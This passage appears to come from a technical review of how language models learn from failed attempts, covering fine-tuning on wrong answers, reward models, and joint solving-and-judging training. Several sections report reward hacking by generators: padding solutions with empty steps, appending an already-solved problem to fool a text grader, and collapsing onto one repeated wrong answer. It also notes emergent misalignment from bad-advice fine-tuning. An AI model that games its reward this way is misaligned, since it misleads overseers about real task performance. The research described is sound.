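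Other studies have also found that solutions with wrong final answers contain many correct steps. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), language models graded the steps of such attempts and judged them correct or mostly correct in 91% of attempts by a Qwen3 model and 82% by a Qwen2.5 model. As a control, the paper replaced the wrong attempts with the same number of additional right ones, and general reasoning scores were about the same. This supports keeping wrong attempts when right ones are scarce, but gives no reason to prefer them.

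Discarding wrong answers also changes which problems remain. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on about 1,000 solutions with training on the 421 that were correct, and found that the filter mainly removed long solutions to hard problems. The paper concludes that the reasoning process can matter more than the final answer. But the full set was more than twice as large and covered harder problems, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of including wrong answers. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that student models trained on a stronger model's wrong-answer solutions could outperform those trained on human-written ones. The style of a solution seems to matter a good deal, independently of whether its answer is right.

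Answer format probably also explains part of Tian and colleagues' gap. The untrained Llama model scored 66.5% on MMLU but 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options and random guessing would get about 10%. A score that low means the software could not read most of the answers. Training a model to finish its answer in a readable form can therefore raise its score without improving its reasoning.

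The 7-billion-parameter student trained on wrong mathematics solutions scored 73.1% on MMLU, almost as high as the 73.4% scored by the student trained on correct MMLU solutions. MMLU tests subjects such as law and medicine. Mathematics solutions can't have taught the student those subjects, so it must already have had the knowledge. The training could have helped by teaching it to reason at length before answering, or to give its answer in the expected form.

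Format probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The same wrong-only student led the right-only one by just 3 points on HeadQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, compared with 21 on MMLU-Pro. If right-only training had simply made the student bad at naming an option, the student should have done badly on both. Researchers could settle the question by re-marking the same outputs with a more flexible checker and removing the 2,599 doubtful solutions from the training set.

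These students also learned from another model's failures. Tian and colleagues' results concern which of a teacher's outputs to keep, whereas a model fine-tuned on its own wrong answers has no teacher to learn from.

### Rewarding a model's own wrong answers

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, ran a test that comes closer to that case. Their method groups several attempts and rewards all of them if at least one is right. Some wrong attempts are therefore rewarded, and the researchers tested whether this explained the method's gains. They used ordinary reinforcement learning but gave 10%, 30% or 50% of the wrong answers the same reward as a right one. The task was to find a path through a small maze drawn in text, with 32 attempts at each maze.

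Accuracy fell steadily as the share of rewarded wrong answers rose, both for single attempts and for several attempts together, and it kept falling as training went on. Rewarding wrong answers therefore cannot explain the team method's gains. The method's team rewards, averaged over all possible teams, still penalize a wrong attempt. For pairs drawn from the eight attempts at the milk problem, the formula gives each wrong attempt an advantage of −0.45, compared with −0.77 in GRPO.

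GRPO's advantage formula suggests why even a few false rewards do damage. If all 32 attempts at a maze fail but three are rewarded by mistake, each of the three has an advantage of +3.1 instead of zero, and the model learns to repeat three arbitrary wrong paths. False rewards therefore mislead training most on the hardest mazes, where the model has no correct attempts to offset them.

This result is compatible with Tian and colleagues'. A maze checker can test whether a path reaches the exit, so hardly any of the "wrong" answers would have been right. The model was also repeating its own mistakes instead of copying a stronger model's reasoning, and the false rewards competed directly with the true ones.

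Training a model to imitate deliberately wrong answers can also make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) had GPT-4o write correct, obviously incorrect and subtly incorrect replies to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, mathematics and science. Fine-tuning on any of the incorrect sets produced the effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found the same in OLMo 3 7B, an open model. Over 95% of its answers to test questions were acceptable before training on bad advice, and more than 40% were misaligned afterwards. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) links the effect to whether the model believes the training answers are wrong. Mildly wrong mathematics, which a model may well accept as correct, led to 4% misaligned answers, while the most plainly wrong dataset led to over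 60%. Ordinary failures may carry a lower risk because they are attempts at a correct answer, often made with no sign of the error, but these experiments did not test them. The risk could be higher when a strong model imitates a weak one, since the strong model may recognise the mistakes.

### Adding a label, or a second set of weights

Labeling a wrong solution lets a model learn from it without treating it as an example to follow. Tian and colleagues cite two 2024 papers that add a marker or prefix to separate right solutions from wrong ones during fine-tuning. The model learns a different distribution of solutions for each label, and users prompt it with the "right" label. It also practices steps that both kinds of solution share, such as adding up quantities, under either label. The loss doesn't directly lower the probability of a wrong solution under the "right" label, so the method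 depends on the model learning to change its output based on the label.

A model trained this way can also act as a verifier. By Bayes' rule, the odds that solution y to problem x is right are

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid x,y)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid x,y)} = \frac{p(y\mid x,\text{right})}{p(y\mid x,\text{wrong})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{right}\mid x)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid x)}$$

The last fraction is the same for every solution to a problem, so dividing each solution's probability under the "right" label by its probability under the "wrong" label is enough to rank them.

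In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) built Likra, which uses this ratio but with separate weights instead of labels. They trained one LoRA adapter on questions with right answers and another, the "negative head", on questions with wrong answers. Both used ordinary fine-tuning, so the negative head learned to imitate mistakes. Likra scores each option in a multiple-choice question by subtracting its log-probability under the negative head from that under the first adapter.

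One of their questions asks which substance is a compound. Table salt is the right answer, and salt water is a tempting wrong one. Suppose the first adapter gives table salt a probability of 0.30 and salt water 0.35, so on its own it would choose salt water. If the negative head gives them 0.05 and 0.40, the ratios of the first adapter's probabilities to the negative head's are 6 for table salt and about 0.9 for salt water, so the system chooses table salt.

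These are the accuracies of Mistral-7B, in percent, on ARC-Challenge's science questions and on HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a text:

| System | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 60.0 | 83.2 |
| Fine-tuned on right answers | 66.3 | 84.7 |
| Likra, with the negative head | 81.2 | 96.3 |

Most of the gain on the science questions came between 64 and 128 wrong examples, where just eight more updates added nearly 15 points. Likra worked almost as well when trained only on wrong answers, with the untrained model replacing the adapter trained on right answers. Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't teach a model much science, so the negative head must draw on knowledge the model already had.

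Training on wrong options from the same question worked best, but even unrelated text from another test brought accuracy to 70%. After training on wrong options, the negative head gave higher probability to the wrong options of new questions and lower probability to the right ones, although it had never seen an answer marked right. It may have partly learned how test writers phrase wrong options, which would help little in judging a model's free-form solutions.

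Likra is closer to a verifier than to an improved generator. Neither adapter gives better answers because of the wrong examples, and the negative head would tend to answer questions wrongly. The gain appears only when the system compares the two adapters' scores for a given list of options. Hamdan and Yuret acknowledge that Likra can't easily be used to generate text, and they tested it only on multiple-choice questions.

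### Training on corrected answers

Once a teacher corrects a failed output, it becomes an ordinary correct training example. Tian and colleagues cite several papers in which a teacher rewrites or refines wrong solutions before fine-tuning. The single-step repairs of Yang, Bai and colleagues work similarly, except that the model corrects its own attempt.

Fine-tuning a generator on correct solutions does not always improve it. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), two models revised their own failed attempts until some were right, then rewrote those answers as clean solutions that did not mention the earlier failures. Fine-tuning on the rewritten solutions slightly improved programming and science scores, but accuracy on the 500 MATH problems fell from 84.1% to 76.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 89.1% to 81.3% for Olmo-3-7B. The researchers suggest that a model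 wrote these solutions with help it lacks at test time, so imitating them pulls it away from its usual way of reasoning. Repairing only one step of a failed attempt would keep more of the model's own text.

### Showing failures in the prompt

When a failed attempt appears in the prompt, the model can react to it instead of copying it. *ReflectRL* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 69,000 wrong solutions collected from DeepSeek-R1 as hints in reinforcement learning. The model being trained makes eight attempts at each problem. Early in training, some of the prompts include a failed solution and ask the model to find the mistake and solve the problem, while the rest contain only the problem. The share with a failed solution gradually shrinks to zero, because the model won't have such hints when it is used after training.

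Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times, four times with a failed solution in the prompt and four times without. Two of the attempts with the failed solution succeed, and the other six attempts fail. If all eight are in one GRPO group, each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Without the failed solution in any prompt, all eight attempts might have failed, and the model would have learned nothing from them. But the rewarded answers were all written with the failed solution in the prompt, so any improvement on prompts without one has to come through the shared weights.

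With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method raised the average on six mathematics benchmarks from 37.0% with plain GRPO to 42.4%. More than half of that gain came from Minerva, where the score rose from 19.1% to 37.5%, and accuracy on the 500 MATH problems did not change. The average on three non-mathematical tests rose from 20.9% to 40.0%, mostly because the ARC-Challenge score rose from 22.5%, which is below chance for four-option questions, to 65.4%.

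Format is again a likely cause. In another experiment by Bi and colleagues, a baseline model scored 0.8% on a four-option science test, where guessing would score about 25%, so most of its answers must have been unreadable. The mathematics gains are therefore better evidence than the transfer to other subjects.

Bi and colleagues found that how much a failed solution improved the model's performance on a problem depended heavily on where the failure came from. DeepSeek-R1's failures helped most, and the benefit grew during training. The model's own failures helped only a little, while a weaker model's failures, or R1's failures on a different problem, made it do worse. Both the correct opening of a failed solution and the part containing the error contributed, but showing only the final wrong answer was worse than showing nothing. As with imitation, much of the value comes from a stronger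 model's partial work. Showing R1's correct solutions instead gave a quick early improvement, but then the model changed too sharply and training collapsed.

A model's own failures can still help it search for an answer. Chen, Xu and colleagues' main method, LEAF, shows the model its previous attempt at a problem, whether it passed, and any error messages from running code. The model then tries again, starting fresh every five attempts. When the model sampled answers independently, 47% of its wrong answers to the 500 MATH problems repeated an earlier wrong answer. Feedback made these repeats less common.

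On four benchmarks, 24 independent attempts solved 77.4% of problems for Qwen3-8B and 78.2% for Olmo-3-7B. With LEAF, the figures were 80.8% and 84.5%. In a single run, removing the previous attempt lowered the share of problems solved, averaged over the two models, from 82.7% to 81.1%. Removing the feedback instead lowered it to 80.8%.

Up to this point, the weights have not changed. To improve the generator, LEAF uses the model as its own teacher. The student answers the problem without any history, while the teacher sees a history that earlier led to a right answer. Training moves the student's probability for each token of its own answer towards the teacher's. On held-out problems in programming, mathematics and science, average single-answer accuracy rose from 59.4% to 64.7% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 63.1% with GRPO. For Olmo-3-7B, it rose from 59.9% to 63.0%, compared with 60.4% with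 GRPO.

The trained models' answers were on average 1.6 times as long, so part of this gain may come from longer reasoning, especially for Qwen3-8B, whose thinking mode the researchers had switched off.

They also tested how the choice of history affects the teacher. The Qwen teacher solved 85.7% of the training problems when the history had earlier led to a right answer, and 55.7% when it had led to a wrong one. For Olmo, the figures were 78.4% and 58.1%. Chen, Xu and colleagues call the second group "failure traces" because the answer the model wrote next was wrong, but a history in either group can contain a failed attempt.

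The selection itself produces some of this gap, because a history that led to a right answer once is likely to do so again. The test also measured only the teacher's accuracy and did not train students on the second group. It supports keeping the histories that help the model recover, but does not show how much worse a student would do if trained on the others.

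## Using a learned reward model to train the generator

Failed outputs can also help train the generator indirectly. A developer trains a reward model on right and wrong attempts, as for reranking, and then uses its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. If the reward model has learned to penalize solutions that ignore unsold stock, the generator gets a low score whenever it makes that mistake on a new problem, and training makes the mistake rarer. This can work even on problems with no known answer.

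The evidence is mixed on whether a reward model that picks good answers out of a batch is also good for training the generator. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models at selecting answers. It finds their advantage less clear in reinforcement learning, where using them can lead to severe reward hacking, meaning that the generator learns to raise its score without doing the task better.

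### One reward model in both jobs

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used the same kinds of reward model for reranking and for training, with a 70-billion-parameter generator and GSM8K problems. For training, the generator wrote 96 solutions to each problem, the outcome model picked the one with the highest score, and the researchers fine-tuned the generator on it. With the process model, the generator wrote 96 versions of each step, kept the best one and continued from there. They ran up to five rounds. In the results below, every system picks its answer from 96 samples, and the last column is the share of right answers with at least one faulty step:

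| Training of the generator | Selection method | Wrong answers (%) | Faulty reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Voting | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Human solutions | Outcome model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Then its own solutions that pass the final-answer check | Outcome model | 14.2 | 3.7 |
| Then solutions chosen by the outcome model | Outcome model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Then solutions built with the process model | Process model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

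Reranking with the outcome model cut the error rate by 7.5 points. Also training the generator with such a model cut it by another 2.1 points, or 28 of the 1,319 test problems. That figure may overstate the benefit of the training, because the researchers chose the round with the lowest test error out of five. Every row of the table includes voting or reranking, so the table doesn't show how often a single answer was right.

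The reward model had a larger effect on reasoning when the generator started from five worked examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning on human solutions. Faulty steps appeared in 12.4% of its right answers after training on the final-answer check, and in 5.5% after training with the outcome model. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome model's scores agreed more closely with human labels for the steps than with the final-answer labels it had trained on, so it could favour sound reasoning, which the check could not. However, the human raters often disagreed. The 12.4% is an average, and the figure is 2.1% if both raters must find a fault and 22.8% if only one must.

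Wang, Li and colleagues also used their Math-Shepherd process model both to train the generator and to rerank its answers. Training the generator with it raised the accuracy of majority voting on the generator's answers to MATH problems by 7 points. But after that training, the process model was worse than majority voting at reranking those answers.

### Adding a reward model to an exact check

Many training problems in mathematics come with answers, so a developer can already mark each attempt exactly. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested whether a reward model adds anything to that mark. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO and tested it on MATH. Greedy answers take the most probable token every time, and sampled answers use a temperature of 1. The scores are percentages, and the last three rows are repairs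 explained below:

| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Check only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Check and outcome model | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Check and process model, after one pass | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| Check and process model, with Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Check and process model, with Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| Check and process model, with both | 31.4 | 28.2 |

The outcome model made no difference in training the generator. It estimates whether an answer is right, but checking against the answer key already determines that exactly during training. The estimate is far more useful in reranking, because a new problem has no answer key.

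The process model made the generator worse than it had been before training. The reason lies in how the rewards added up. The researchers gave a right answer 5 points and added the process model's score for each of the K steps:

$$R = 5\cdot\mathrm{correct} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

A correct five-step solution whose steps each score 0.95 earns 4.75 for the steps and 5 for the answer, or 9.75 in total. A solution with 150 such steps earns 142.5 for the steps alone, even if its answer is wrong. The generator therefore gains far more from writing extra steps than from solving the problem.

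The generator learned to pad its solutions. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98 although they contained no working. It then added steps of a word or less, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2 but still increased the solution's total reward, which reached 146.42. Later in training, some steps were a single emoji.

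The labels help explain why the process model scored empty steps so highly. The researchers labelled steps with the *Math-Shepherd* method, which counts a step as good if a model can still reach the right answer from there. A model can still do so after an empty step like "Understand pattern", so the method counts that step as good even though its advantage is about zero.

### Two repairs

Gao, Xu and colleagues proposed two ways to stop extra steps from earning more. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets any positive result to zero:

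$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

With η at 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0, and a step that scores 0.3 gets −0.6. A hundred and fifty good steps therefore get the same total reward as five, and padding with low-scoring nonsense reduces the generator's reward.

Delta replaces each step's score with that score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing from the process model because the final-answer check covers it. If the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their rewards become 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. PPO uses the sum of the rewards from each step onward, and the process rewards add up to 0.9 for the first step, 0.8 for the second and 0.3 for the third. Each step's total is therefore its own score plus the mark for the final answer, and adding padding later cannot increase it.

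Simpler fixes failed. In tests on artificially padded solutions, dividing the rewards by the number of steps or subtracting a fixed amount per step could still leave the padded version with a higher reward than the original. Rescaling the scores to a standard range worked at first, but accuracy fell sharply from the third pass onwards.

Clip and Delta together removed the damage, but the gain over the check alone was small. Across six Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding the repaired process reward raised sampled accuracy on MATH by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Greedy accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +0.9 points, and pass@16 by between −0.2 and +0.4, so coverage hardly changed. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct tended to produce strange characters when sampled, and its sampled accuracy rose from 52.8% to 81.2%. Little of that rise came from the process reward, since training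 on the check alone reached 80.0%.

### Why training finds flaws that reranking misses

Reranking only chooses among a few answers from a fixed generator. Suppose one answer in a million is padded and the reward model gives it a 3, while ordinary correct answers get a 1. With best-of-64, only about one batch in 16,000 would contain a padded answer, so the flaw would hardly matter.

Training changes what the generator writes. With a KL penalty, the best generator is the original one with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/β). With β at 0.1, the padded answer gains a factor of e²⁰, about 485 million, relative to ordinary right answers, so the ideally trained generator would write it about 99.9% of the time. Training can reach this answer gradually, without finding it by luck. An answer with one spare step already gets a slightly higher reward than an answer without, so spare steps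 become common, and the generator starts to produce answers with two or three of them, which training then rewards.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared training the generator with reranking its outputs, using the same flawed reward models for both. Their prompts were everyday instructions, not reasoning problems. To avoid paying for human judgments at every stage, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" models on these labels. They then used each method to raise the responses' proxy scores, and used the gold model to check whether the responses had really improved.

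In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, which they call overoptimization. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator. The gold scores fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and this β has nothing to do with the KL penalty.

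Reranking and reinforcement learning differ most in how easily they move away from the original generator. For best-of-n reranking, the KL divergence from the original generator is log n − (n−1)/n, so raising it from 5.9 to 10.0 takes 60 times as many samples (60,000 instead of 1,000). In reinforcement learning without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so the same increase takes only about 30% more steps. Reranking therefore needs an impractical amount of compute long before it can make outputs much worse, while a little extra training can push the generator past the point where its outputs are best.

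At equal proxy scores, however, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning and reranking gave similar gold scores, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. A flawed reward model can therefore be useful for training if the developer stops in time. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

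More data makes the proxy safer, but slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their proxies did little better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an upper limit on the true gain:

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

In this formula, σ is the spread in true quality among responses, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is one half, increasing M from 1,000 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 35%. The formula also suggests stopping training once K reaches roughly log(pM), because moving farther from the starting generator cannot raise the limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Aouad and colleagues found that a curve of this shape fitted their experiments closely,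 but they tested best-of-n and a direct reweighting of responses, not reinforcement learning.

### A perfect ranking can teach slowly

Developers usually rate reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs the model orders correctly. That suits best-of-n, where only the order matters. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that training also depends on how far apart the scores are, which they measure as the variance of the scores over the answers the generator is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to this variance to the power −1/3.

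Suppose a reward model scores gibberish near 0, serious but wrong solutions 0.94, and right solutions 0.96. It ranks every pair correctly, so it is a perfect reranker. But if a generator writes only serious solutions and half of them are right, the reward variance is 0.0001. A second reward model that scores wrong solutions 0.1 and right ones 0.9 has a variance of 0.16, 1,600 times as large. The lower limit on the generator's training time is about 12 times as high with the first model.

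The first model might still work well for training a weaker generator. If half of that generator's output is gibberish, the scores are far apart, and training can quickly make the gibberish rarer. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that different generators can need different reward models, so ranking reward models by accuracy alone can be misleading.

The theorems assume exact gradients and very small training steps, and some also assume a much simplified generator. Experiments on preference data with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the theorems. In some cases, training on a learned reward worked better than training on the true reward, because the learned scores were more spread out. But the less accurate a reward model is, the more likely training is to raise its score without raising the true reward.

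### Similar rerankers, very different teachers

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) provide perhaps the cleanest comparison in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They trained two process reward models from the same 14-billion-parameter language model on the same solutions from PRM800K. One learned from the human step labels, while the other used no labels and learned from a language model's probabilities. That language model read several solutions with a plus or minus sign after each step, and the probabilities it gave those signs showed which step was most plausibly the first mistake.

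The figures below are averages over MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench, in percent. The first column of scores is for reranking the answers of a separate 7-billion-parameter generator. The other two are for single answers after reinforcement learning:

| Source of scores | Best-of-8 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | not applicable | 43.2 | 52.6 |
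| Process model with human labels | 60.0 | 45.8 | collapsed |
| Process model without labels | 60.1 | 47.3 | 54.3 |

The two reward models performed equally well as rerankers, but their results differed when they were used to train the generators. With the reward model trained on human labels, training of the 7-billion-parameter generator collapsed in fewer than 50 updates. Training of the smaller generator collapsed after several hundred updates, and its score in the table comes from the last version saved before the collapse. With the reward model trained without human labels, both generators completed their training.

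Padding with good steps can't fully explain these failures, because the training method scored a solution by roughly its lowest step score instead of the sum. Under that rule, 150 steps at 0.95 earn no more than five steps at 0.95. Adding the exact check on a tenth of the problems did not always prevent hacking. Gadetsky and colleagues do not know why the unlabelled model was more resistant to hacking. On a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model, hacking occurred with both.

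Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, found a similar mismatch using data from *Math-Shepherd*. An ordinary process model scored 54.6% in best-of-128 on MATH500 with a 3-billion-parameter generator, against 44.8% for voting. When they used the same type of model as the only reward for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the reward rose sharply while accuracy fell, and the generator's answers became long and almost entirely repetitive.

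Their alternative reward model estimates h, the chance that a step is wrong given that all earlier steps were right, and gives the step a reward of log(1 − h). These rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated chance that the whole solution is right. If every step has a 5% chance of going wrong, the rewards total −0.26 for five steps and −7.7 for 150, so padding now lowers the total. The generator trained on this reward did not collapse. The reward model also did somewhat better than the ordinary one in best-of-128 reranking, at 56.6%, but that difference gave little indication of how differently the two would behave in training.

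A reward model's ability to find mistakes is also an unreliable guide to how well it will train a generator. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained two process reward models that write their verdicts as text, one with an explanation for each step and one without. The version with explanations was slightly worse at locating errors, scoring 65.7 against 67.5 on ProcessBench. But generators trained with it did better, averaging 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for those trained with the other version.

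They also tried majority voting as a reward, treating the most common of 16 answers as correct. At first this worked about as well as an exact check. After 150 updates it collapsed, because the generator had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Voting works as a reranker because independent attempts that agree are often right, but agreement stops being evidence of correctness once the generator is trained to produce it.

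Reward models that write text have some weaknesses of their own. In one run, the generator added an unrelated problem that it had already solved to the end of its answer. The reward model graded that problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real task fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by rejecting any output with more than one final answer or with text after the final answer. When part of the reward was the share of correct steps, the generator split simple operations into many small ones. When the reward was instead divided by the number of steps, the generator put the entire solution into a single step.

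### Where no automatic check exists

Three of these papers report that a learned reward without any answer key beat the exact check. All three trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and they share three benchmarks with a few hundred problems each: MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. These are averages over the three, recalculated from the individual scores, in percent:

| Study | Exact check | Best learned process reward |
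|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Shan and colleagues | 50.9 | 52.4 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 53.7 | 56.1 |
| Gadetsky and colleagues | 52.6 | 54.3 |

The gains are consistent but only 1.4 to 2.3 points. Some of the larger differences in the papers come from the much smaller AIME tests. For example, Zhang, Shan and colleagues report 43.3% on the 2024 AIME for their learned reward and 30.0% for the check, a gap of four problems. Adding the check to their learned reward lowered the score to 33.3%, which suggests that much of the gap was chance.

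A learned reward can work better than an exact check because it can give a lower score to a correct answer reached by luck and different scores to attempts that all fail. In two of the studies, it may also pass on knowledge from a larger model. The generator had 7 billion parameters, while the reward models of Rahman and colleagues and Gadetsky and colleagues had 14 billion. The labels in *ScalePRM* came from a 32-billion-parameter model. Such gains may therefore not come only from the generator's own failures.

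When the answers are known, it makes sense to start with the exact check. A learned reward is then optional, and it needs monitoring. It becomes necessary when no program can mark the work, as with essays, advice or most proofs written in ordinary language. Liu, Xu and colleagues say it is also needed for problems whose reference answers would be too expensive to obtain. They warn that many reward models become unreliable when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning differs from their training data, which is likely in these cases.

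Reward hacking is also harder to notice when answers can't be checked. In mathematics, researchers can see accuracy on a test set fall while the reward rises. In other domains they may see only the rising reward, so they need a separate way to judge the finished work.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* used such an arrangement for video editing. One language model scored the agent's individual turns, and a different one helped judge the finished edits in the two tasks where quality is partly subjective. When the turn scores had a constant weight, they kept rising after update 30 while the scores for the finished edits fell. The agent made 166 tool calls per task, compared with 52 after training on final results alone, and hit a limit before finishing in 44.1% of attempts.

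The remedy was to shrink the weight during training. It stayed constant for 20 updates, fell to zero over the next ten, and remained there for the last 20. Unfinished attempts fell to 6.2%. On the longest task, which covers sound and transitions, the score rose to 0.293, compared with 0.201 for training on final results alone. The researchers chose this schedule after seeing where the constant-weight run went wrong, so a developer with a new task would probably need a trial run to learn when to reduce the weight.

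## Training one model both to solve and to judge

So far the reward model and the generator have been separate networks. A developer can also train one model both to solve problems and to judge whether an attempt, often its own, is right. The five wrong answers to the milk problem then change the weights used to generate later answers, even though they serve only as judging examples.

Training one model to do both jobs can make it worse at solving. V-STaR's DPO verifier learned to rank solutions by changing how probable they were, and it got worse at writing them. The methods below have the model output a separate verdict, so the judging loss doesn't directly change the probability of any solution and can affect solving only through the shared weights.

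### Reusing every attempt as a judging example

Reinforcement learning produces a large supply of marked answers and normally uses the marks only to train solving. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, use them a second time. Their method, RL^V, takes each attempt from the current batch, adds the question "Is this solution correct? Answer Yes or No", and trains the model to give the right verdict. The joint objective, which training maximises, is

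$$J(\theta) = J_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(c\mid x,y,I)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, J_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning objective, x is the problem, y the attempt, I the question, and c the correct verdict, "Yes" or "No". The constant λ sets how much judging counts. In the milk example, three attempts have the verdict "Yes" and five have "No". If wrong attempts outnumber right ones in a batch, the method repeats right ones until the numbers match, because otherwise the model could do well by always answering "No".

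The trained model reranks its own answers by the probability of "Yes", as the verifiers of Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues do. When both models drew 512 samples per problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 4% higher on MATH500 than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which also judged its own answers but wasn't trained to. The method also used samples up to 32 times as efficiently. Sareen and colleagues also quote a gain of over 20% on MATH from parallel sampling, but that isn't the gap between the two models at equal sample counts.

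Better selection could account for all of that. The evidence for a better solver is a smaller gain in pass@1 at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with leave-one-out PPO. This method is a relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others. The two versions trained for the same length of time. Pass@1 was also much higher with RL^V than before any reinforcement learning (58.6% versus 34.1%), but ordinary solving practice probably produced most of that gain.

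With GRPO, training the model to judge made it worse at solving. As Sareen and colleagues raised λ, the weight on judging, judging accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance on their balanced test, to about 80%, while solving accuracy fell from about 54% to about 35%. With leave-one-out PPO, solving accuracy peaked near λ = 1 and then declined slightly. Judging data can therefore help or harm a solver, depending on the algorithm and the data's weight in training.

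*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer test of the solver. It trains a 4-billion-parameter model both to write programs and to score its own programs two at a time, rewarding scores that are close to the truth. Ordinary reinforcement learning and this joint method each got eight outputs per problem, but the ordinary method used all eight as solutions, while the joint method used four as solutions and four as judgments. Although the jointly trained model had half as much practice at solving, its pass@1 without reranking was higher by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two editions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, and by 8.7 points on a third set, CodeContests.

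When training the model to judge programs, Singh and colleagues rewarded only scores within 0.2 of the right value. If a score of 0.5 earned partial credit whether or not the program was right, the model could give every program 0.5 without judging any of them. They also used only pairs with at least one right program, because training on pairs of wrong programs could lead the model to write empty programs, which are very easy to recognise as wrong. As a result, the model learns nothing about judging from a problem on which every attempt fails, just as a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from such a problem.

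### Practising judgment alone

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the reward for solving. They used three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct. Each model wrote eight answers to each mathematics problem, and a program marked them. The researchers dropped malformed and very long answers, as well as problems the model never answered correctly, then chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers from a wide range of problems. The model judged these answers, and GRPO rewarded it only for correct verdicts. The researchers also used GRPO to train a second copy of each model to solve the problems. Both copies trained for 1,000 steps.

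The first two rows below are average single-answer scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The last three give accuracy at judging solutions written by another model. All scores are percentages:

| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving, after training to solve | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Solving, after training to judge | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
| Tokens per answer, after training to solve | 1,604 | 3,273 | 4,458 |
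| Tokens per answer, after training to judge | 1,227 | 1,936 | 1,152 |
| Judging, before training | 45.6 | 59.8 | 64.5 |
| Judging, after training to solve | 46.0 | 55.2 | 68.8 |
| Judging, after training to judge | 62.3 | 65.7 | 69.5 |

Models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as models trained to solve, and the 7-billion-parameter one used about a quarter as many tokens. Training to solve hardly changed judging in the smallest model, made it worse in the middle one, and improved it in the largest, the 7-billion-parameter model, almost as much as training to judge did. The claim that solving doesn't teach judging is therefore supported mainly by results from the two smaller models.

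The 7-billion-parameter averages were nearly tied, but some of the individual benchmark scores differed widely. The judge-trained model was ahead by 3.8 points on MATH500 and 3.1 on the 2024 AIME, and behind by 5.6 on AMC and 6.4 on the 2025 AIME.

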